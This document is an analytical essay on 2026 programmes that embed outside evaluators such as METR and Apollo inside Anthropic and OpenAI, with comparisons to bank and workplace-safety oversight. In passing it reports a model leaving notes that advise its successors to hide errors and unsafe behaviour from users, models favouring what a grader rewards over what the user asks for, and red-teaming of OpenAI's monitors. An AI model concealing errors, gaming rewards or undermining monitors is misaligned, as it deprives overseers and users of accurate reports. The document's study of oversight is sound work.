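In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though neither the EU's Code of Practice nor any American law required it. Their chief executives had publicly promised this in September. Each company then wrote its own terms, and OpenAI's were much narrower than Anthropic's.

### From promise to contract

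In June 2026 the non-profit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI let METR query the model remotely, including a version without the usual safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post.

Testers who see only the finished model also start too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model or how staff respond to a warning.

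Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and return visits brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

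On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The contracts took longer. Both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This fear is hard to address because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. For instance, a developer's training method is valuable to its rivals, but it may also be the reason the model cheats.

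On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had become more open only recently.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. (Alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend.)

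The METR team is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak the architecture. It plans to share architectural details when they really matter, after internal approval. Even with this exception, the team has less access than an AAL-3 auditor, who would have full sight of every model.

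METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. These are far better terms than METR had for its June test at OpenAI.

The team also has to keep its work confidential from other METR staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it means the six team members have to check one another's reasoning without the colleagues who would be best placed to spot a mistake.

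Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- The third adds access like an employee's, and METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic announced the scheme.

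SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that had four days with OpenAI's Astra, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anthropic also plans to work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models and attack their safeguards. Anthropic was in talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

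Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. It is sensible to start small with a new evaluator, but an evaluator that hopes for better terms has a reason to be lenient. Its position is a little like that of Gujarat's pollution auditors, who needed the factories they audited to hire them again.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and doesn't need the bank's invitation, whereas Anthropic chose METR and presumably could choose a different evaluator next time.

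### METR's study of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November METR published the findings of a different project, begun before the September pledge. METR had studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own estimates of progress. METR also interviewed Anthropic's researchers.

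METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That is twice the average pace of those two years, so if progress sped up during them, the past year's pace was less than twice that of the year before.

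METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI itself had caused much of it. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon. METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would slow progress much within 12 months.

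METR attached many caveats to the estimate, including that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, where a computer can easily check answers. Members of the team disagreed, and their view of possible bottlenecks changed during the work. The estimate therefore depends heavily on judgement, so it is important that others can check the evidence.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the speed-up in AI development.

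Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worried about.

That is a good argument against publishing a recipe, but it's less clear that it applies to most of METR's best evidence. Outsiders can't judge this because Anthropic chose the redactions and also benefited from them. It was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons both to hide its methods and to look responsible. Both of McCandlish's arguments are weaker against showing the full report to officials who are bound to secrecy.

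Still, the redactions didn't hide the main finding, even though it was awkward for the company, whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which nobody could have discovered from the public report alone.

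### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with four evaluators, and gave each a different task.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks. METR will choose its own priorities within that run, and can study saved copies of the model, records of its attempts at tasks and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment.

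Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it computes an answer, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make models safer. It will also publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it makes Goodfire more like a consultant than an auditor. The work may be just as useful for safety, but outsiders shouldn't treat it as a check on the company.

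METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors, the software that checks the company's AI agents for misbehaviour. METR said in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had already spent three weeks attacking those monitors and had found several new weaknesses.

The table compares the two companies' programmes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR and SecureBio; Faculty planned | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
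| Scope | METR: risks, incidents and safety practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | A separate task for each evaluator |
| Staff and duration | Six from METR; no end date reported | Six from Apollo for four months; unclear for the others |
| Systems | METR: roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Models, code, data and records that OpenAI selects for each task |
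| People | Staff may treat the METR team as colleagues | Apollo and Transluce: staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others | METR takes no payment; unclear for the others |
| Publication | METR needs no approval; SecureBio does | Apollo publishes two reports after redaction; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | METR: narrow categories fixed in advance, which it can challenge publicly | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence; it can explain the effect |
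| Channel to government | None reported | None reported |

### What Apollo can see, ask and publish

Apollo has described its agreement in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the word "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the developer's controls on them. OpenAI had reported behaviour of this kind in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during its training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

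Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

PwC also tested a list of claims at Facebook, and approved controls that later proved useless against Cambridge Analytica. OpenAI's claims are much better because each could turn out to be false in a way that matters, but they are also hard to establish. To support the third claim, Apollo would need to know about all of a model's internal use, just as an auditor checking for untested models needs a complete list of models.

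For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected models and copies saved at different points in training, along with relevant training data, test results and records of suspicious behaviour. Apollo can query the saved copies and see which behaviour the training rewarded, so it can look for when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Earlier joint work had found that as this kind of training continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asks for.

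OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything just because it might look bad. That promise is hard to enforce because almost any record of how a company trains its models contains intellectual property, and Apollo can't inspect the material OpenAI withholds.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer therefore can't take a concern to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Congress addressed a similar problem after the 737 MAX crashes by barring Boeing from forbidding its FAA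 delegates to talk to the regulator.

Apollo may not publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could only disclose this and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

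The rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a careful auditor looks for a second source anyway. But an attestation is a statement by the company's management, and the FTC's 2020 order forbade Facebook's assessor to rely primarily on that kind of evidence. The rule also works worst for questions of governance, because the only people who know whether an executive pressured a safety team to approve a launch may be those who were in the room.

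Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot remove material because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

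### How employee-like is the access?

Critics quickly pointed out that these terms don't match Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

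Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

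OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

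This reply is a reasonable defence of the programme as a first step. OpenAI had little experience of letting outsiders study a model during training, and Anthropic's lower tiers are restrictive too. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about Altman's pledge. Anthropic had given six people employee-like access a month earlier, despite the lack of standards. Mowshowitz is glad that the programme exists, but notes that OpenAI tied it to the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. He suspects that the company is retreating from the pledge, and hopes the pilot will be a step towards fulfilling it.

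OpenAI had by then fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried the company was backing away from embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio gives no explanation from OpenAI for the dismissals, and the employees' later criticism doesn't establish why they were fired. Losing Korbak still matters to evaluators, because outsiders new to a company's systems depend on insiders who know where to look.

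In early December Apollo, one of the evaluators, joined the disagreement. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's work as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

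If Meinke is right, Apollo could say something about whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use. The two sides may have read the contract differently, since it covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. The public knows about the dispute because Apollo was free to describe the limits of its work. But that freedom doesn't get Apollo the missing records, and nobody outside OpenAI has the authority to decide who is right.

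### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably stop working with any one developer without closing down.

Developers do, however, give METR access to models and free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of a model. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have done so. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. The access is more important, because METR can't do this kind of work without it and a developer can refuse it to a critic. In the formula from Gujarat, V would then be the value of getting access again instead of the next fee.

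OpenAI has paid outside assessors before. It gave them money or subsidised computing, and payment never depended on whether the results were favourable, according to Stan Ventures, a marketing blog that summarised the company's policy. The fees, if any, for Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire under the November agreements are unclear. Goodfire has another commercial connection to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

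Donations avoid the auditee-pays model, but they would be a less steady source of funding than a levy on developers. Each new AI model or developer requires more evaluators, and donations won't necessarily grow to match, because donors can lose interest or prefer other projects. Donors also have views about AI, so an evaluator that relied on a few of them might find it hard to publish a conclusion they disliked.

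### No line to the government

None of the reported terms requires evaluators to tell a government what they find, or gives them a right to do so in confidence. CNA describes METR's freedom to publish and the limits on it, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes reports for the public, but neither mentions officials as readers.

Officials can read what the evaluators publish. Evaluators also talk to lawmakers, and in September METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face attack. But evaluators' confidentiality agreements would probably stop them from giving officials the parts of a report that a developer had redacted, unless a court or legislature compelled them to.

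Suppose METR discovered that Anthropic had weakened an important safeguard, and the details fell into a redacted category. METR could publish its conclusion that the risk had risen and complain about the redaction, but an official who wanted to know which safeguard had been weakened would have to ask Anthropic. The European Commission could legally demand an answer, while an American agency might have to rely on the company's goodwill. Apollo would be in an even weaker position than METR if it learned of such a problem from an OpenAI employee and OpenAI refused to attest to it.

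Anthropic and OpenAI could deal with this fairly easily in their contracts, without waiting for a new law. They could waive confidentiality for serious breaches, as British firms must in the FCA's skilled person reviews, and name an office that evaluators may call.

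## Who should read the findings: government alone or the public too

METR and Apollo can publish much of what they learn inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have no agreed way to report the rest to a government. Swiss bank auditors instead report in full to the supervisor and publish nothing. Whether the public should also see AI auditors' findings depends on what harm publication would do and whether officials can be trusted to act on private reports.

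### The case for telling only the government

Publishing an audit in full could expose a developer's trade secrets and help attackers get past its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues add that such details often take an expert to interpret, so most citizens would gain little from reading them.

These are strong arguments for withholding details, but an auditor could say publicly that a model's safeguards are weak without explaining how to defeat them. Attackers would learn which model to try first, though FAR.AI's tests showed they can already find that out cheaply.

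Two other arguments for secrecy apply to conclusions as well. People may speak more freely if they know that only officials will read the result, as INPO argued about nuclear plants and HSBC about its monitor. Secrecy also gives a company time to fix a problem before its customers and investors panic. Such a panic can destroy a bank that might otherwise have survived.

But officials may waste that time. They may ignore a warning, as the Bank of England did with BCCI, or bury one that would expose their own mistakes. They may also go easy on a company with friends in government, or threaten a company that has none. Stein and colleagues link the independence of public bodies to public scrutiny, and officials who act on secret reports face much less scrutiny. If no public action follows a confidential audit, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor found nothing, officials got the problem fixed,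 or officials ignored it.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served technology and life sciences companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of the new money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they took out more than $40 billion, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next day.

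The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal notices that a bank must fix a problem), about three times as many as similar banks had. All 31 were confidential.

| Date | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how the bank prepares for withdrawals | No |
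| 31 May 2022 | Supervisors tell the bank that its risk management programme "is not effective" | No |
| 17 August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time in at least five years | No |
| 15 November 2022 | Supervisors tell the bank that its interest rate models are unreliable | No |
| 24 February 2023 | The bank publishes its accounts with a clean opinion from KPMG | Yes |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss and tries to raise capital | Yes |

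Supervisors spent the bank's last months gathering more evidence. They took more than seven months to draft an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In 2021 they had dropped a similar agreement about the bank's information technology because they felt policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on firms and to meet a higher standard of proof, though there was no formal policy of leniency toward banks.

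Internal checks on the supervisors didn't solve this. The Federal Reserve's head office grades the regional Reserve Banks, which do most of the supervision. According to the Federal Reserve, the head office rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022.

The public learned about the findings seven weeks after the failure, when the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review by staff who had not supervised the bank. It also released examination reports and letters that normally stay confidential, because it considered the events exceptional. The review describes the supervisors' mistakes frankly, but it came too late for anyone to press them to act before the bank failed.

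Publishing the six findings earlier might have helped. If depositors had read them in November 2021, before interest rates rose, some would probably have left while the bank could still sell its securities without large losses. By early 2023, the same news might well have started the run that happened anyway. Keeping the findings secret gave the bank time to fix its problems, but the bank didn't fix them, and the findings became more dangerous to reveal.

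KPMG signed its clean opinion 14 days before the bank failed. The firm had access to the Federal Reserve's letters and had met the supervisors every quarter, but it decided their criticisms had no bearing on its audit. KPMG's lead partner said the firm wasn't responsible for assessing whether a client's business strategy was reckless, according to *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. KPMG replied that the regulators had also thought the bank unlikely to fail. The staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards.

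KPMG had checked 64 possible signs that Silicon Valley Bank might go out of business and initially decided that none applied, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG’s Work for Silicon Valley Bank Exposes Audit Limits* (2025). Auditors rarely warn publicly that a bank might fail, because the warning may start a run. James Cox, a law professor at Duke, suggests that auditors list the facts behind their view that a company will survive, along with any weaknesses that could undermine that view. An AI auditor could do the same, for example by stating that a model is safe to release only while the developer keeps monitoring how people use it.

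A public audit opinion on an AI developer must cover what its readers care about. KPMG's opinion covered the bank's accounts and its controls over financial reporting, but depositors wanted to know whether they would get their money back.

### What changed when regulators published more

American regulators generally kept their enforcement orders against banks confidential until 1989, when Congress required them to publish formal orders. Some people feared that publication would cause bank runs and make examiners less forthcoming, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Supervisory Enforcement Actions Since FIRREA and FDICIA*.

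Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, compared orders from before the change with orders published between 1989 and 1997. They traced the earlier orders through public notices that had ended them, and found some from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives.

Banking regulators acted more often and sooner once the public could see their orders, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*. In counties with more newspapers per capita, they were 40% more likely to issue an order than before orders became public, and they intervened 31% faster. This suggests that they cared about their reputations.

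The orders also became 46% longer, contained more boilerplate, and were harder to read. Regulators relied more on publicly visible signs of trouble. Officials overseeing AI might similarly concentrate on incidents already in the news and neglect problems only the auditor had seen.

The fear of runs had some basis. Depositors withdrew uninsured money from banks that received public orders. Those banks were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks that had received confidential orders, and they failed nearly nine months sooner, even though their capital improved. Some of the failed banks might have recovered if their orders had been confidential. Others were probably beyond saving, and closing them sooner may have reduced the losses.

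Publication may not explain all of these changes, because the same law also strengthened regulators' powers and many savings institutions were failing at the time. Kleymenova and Tomy found that their results remained after accounting for that crisis. The regulators' new powers applied everywhere, so they don't easily explain the differences between counties.

The evidence that publicity makes officials more diligent probably applies to AI better than the evidence about bank runs does. A developer has no depositors who can withdraw its funds in two days, and losing customers doesn't make its model more dangerous. Lost revenue might tempt the developer to spend less on safety, but this would happen slowly enough for officials to respond.

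Under the 1989 rule, regulators publish the final order but not the findings behind it, and they don't have to publish informal agreements like the one they were drafting for Silicon Valley Bank. That bank's customers would probably have learned nothing even if the supervisors had finished the agreement in time. A law on AI audits should therefore make publication depend on what the auditor found, so that officials can't avoid it by choosing an informal agreement.

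Publicity can also affect companies that the regulator hasn't named. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers it had fined at least $40,000. Employers fined slightly less got no press release, although their violations might have been almost as serious. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations.

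After OSHA issued a press release about safety violations at one workplace, other workplaces complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seemed to be trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association cautions that the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect.

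One press release could replace 210 inspections partly because it reached many employers. Johnson told *Safety+Health* that after a press release OSHA makes about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles. There are only half a dozen frontier developers, so publicity would replace far fewer inspections. It might still affect each developer strongly, because AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. However, OSHA publicized violations for which it had already fined the employer, so Johnson's study doesn't show what would happen if an agency published an auditor's doubts.

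Publishing enforcement orders also lets outsiders track how often regulators act. Enforcement actions by three federal bank regulators have fallen steadily since the Obama administration, according to National Mortgage News' *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution compared two of the regulators and blamed the Fed's larger decline on "a culture of regulatory laxity". The counts don't prove him right, but outsiders couldn't have raised the question if the orders had been secret.

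### What silence tells an outsider

Outsiders lose information if they see only the government's actions and not the audit findings. Suppose 10 of 100 developers have a serious defect. Auditors find 8 of the 10 defects and raise no false alarms. The government visibly acts on half of these findings, for example by fining the developer, so 4 developers face action.

If the audits are confidential, outsiders know only that the other 96 developers have faced no action. Six of those 96 have a defect, so the chance that any one of them does is 6/96, or 6.25%. If auditors publish their opinions, 92 developers get a clean opinion and 2 of those have a defect, so the chance for a developer with a clean opinion is 2/92, or about 2.2%. Publication would also identify the 4 developers whose defects the government knew about but took no visible action to fix.

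In general, let p be the share of developers with a defect, d the share of defects that auditors find, and a the share of findings on which the government visibly acts. After silence, the chance of a defect is

p(1 − da) / (1 − pda)

For a published clean opinion, the chance is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), which does not depend on *a*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a defect after silence | Chance after a clean opinion |
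|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.25% | 2.2% |
| Government acts on every finding | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Government acts on no findings | 10% | 2.2% |
| Publication makes staff so guarded that auditors find only 40% of defects | 6.25% | 6.25% |

If the government always acted, outsiders could learn as much from its silence as from a clean opinion. But they don't know how often it acts, so they can't tell which row applies. The government might have privately persuaded the other 4 developers to fix their defects. Only 2 of the 96 would then still have a defect, but outsiders couldn't distinguish this from the government having done nothing.

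The last row gives the strongest argument for secrecy. If publication halved the share of defects that auditors found, outsiders would learn no more from a clean opinion than they do now from silence, and officials would learn less. No study cited here measures how much candour an AI auditor would lose, but an auditor with access to records and logs would probably lose less than one who relied mainly on interviews.

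### Publishing part of the findings

The simplest compromise is for the auditor to publish a short opinion and give the government a confidential full report. A developer could misuse this arrangement by negotiating a narrow scope, so that its public chatbot got a clean opinion while the auditor ignored a riskier internal model. An auditor who wanted to keep the client could put bad news in vague language, and officials could cite the opinion as an excuse for not acting on the full report. The law should therefore specify the questions that every opinion must answer, including whether the auditor found any serious defect that the developer hasn't fixed. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, which would help readers judge opinions whose evidence they can't see.

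Delayed publication gives engineers time to close a security hole before attackers read about it. But a developer could use the delay to sign up customers or sell shares to investors who don't know about the problem, and officials could keep extending the delay until after an election. Even a short delay matters in AI, because the developer might replace the model before the public reads about it. The law should set a fixed publication date and let officials extend it only for technical details that would still help an attacker.

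Another option is to publish a finding only if the developer doesn't fix the problem in time, as the PCAOB does with its criticisms of audit firms. This gives the developer a strong reason to fix it, and it makes the absence of a published finding better evidence that a developer has no remaining defect. If developers in the example fixed 6 of the 8 defects and the government published the other 2, only 2 of the 98 unnamed developers, or about 2%, would still have a defect.

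A developer could abuse this rule by making a problem disappear on paper. Silicon Valley Bank did something similar in April 2022, when it dealt with a breach of its own limit on interest rate risk by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits. It also switched to gentler assumptions in its tests of how it would cope with withdrawals. An official who wanted to protect a developer, or just to close the file, could accept such a fix, so someone else should retest the safeguard, preferably an auditor who didn't recommend the fix.

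Legislators could read the full report in confidence and ask why officials hadn't acted. But they might leak the worst parts about a company their party dislikes, or warn a donor about an investigation. Giving access to senior members of both main parties would make it harder for one side to hide a finding, but more people could then leak it. Without a clear right to see reports, legislators may get them much too late. The Senate subcommittee's investigation of KPMG took 28 months, and the subcommittee's Democratic staff want Congress to clarify its right to see inspection information about auditors.

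Insurers that read the findings could charge a careless developer more, as the nuclear industry's insurer can after reading INPO's evaluations. They could also use the findings to refuse valid claims, or drop a developer, which would signal to the market that something was wrong. A contract could limit insurers to using the findings for pricing. Insurers can't replace public readers, though, because they have no reason to tell anyone else about dangers they don't cover.

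Finally, the auditor could control the redactions instead of the developer. This would have helped METR, because Anthropic removed the best evidence METR had about the pace of Anthropic's research. But a careless auditor might publish something that helped attackers, and a dishonest one could use the threat of publication to win more work. An auditor who depended on the developer's fees might redact whatever the developer wanted. A safer design would have the auditor propose redactions and an independent arbitrator settle disputes quickly. The developer would have to show what harm each disputed passage would cause.

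### When the government is a customer or an ally

Suppose a defence ministry relies on a developer's model to analyse intelligence, and an auditor reports that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. Suspending the model would disrupt the ministry's work and embarrass the people who bought it. Officials could classify the report for genuine security reasons, but the secrecy could also make it easier for them to keep using the model and avoid embarrassment.

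If the government visibly acted on only one in ten findings about its own suppliers, the public would learn little from seeing no action against a supplier. By the earlier formula, that supplier would still have a 9.3% chance of having a serious defect, barely below the 10% chance before any audit.

Political ties can have the same effect without a contract. President Trump signed the White House Accord with the heads of six companies, so an official who reported a serious fault at one of them would be criticizing a partner in a presidential initiative. The official might stay quiet without being ordered to, just as staff dropped their plans for Silicon Valley Bank in 2021 based on a guess about what policymakers wanted.

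A government could also use a confidential report against a developer it disliked. It could leak one bad finding while keeping quiet about worse ones at a competitor it favored, or threaten a leak unless the developer changed an unrelated policy. Publishing an opinion on the same questions for every developer would help the targeted company defend itself.

Government purchasing can still help. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy, with especially strong rules in fields such as health and defence. A buyer should see the audit before it signs a contract, because it loses influence once it has signed and come to depend on the model. The agency that buys the model should not be the only one to receive the report or decide what happens after a bad finding.

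At least one reader of the findings should be outside the executive's control, such as a legislative committee or a national audit office. A foreign regulator could also help. The European Union's AI Office already receives safety reports from American developers and has less reason to protect the Pentagon's suppliers, though it might favour European competitors. For military uses, the auditor could keep the system's purpose and location secret but still publish whether the developer had fixed the defect, because millions of civilians may be using the same model.
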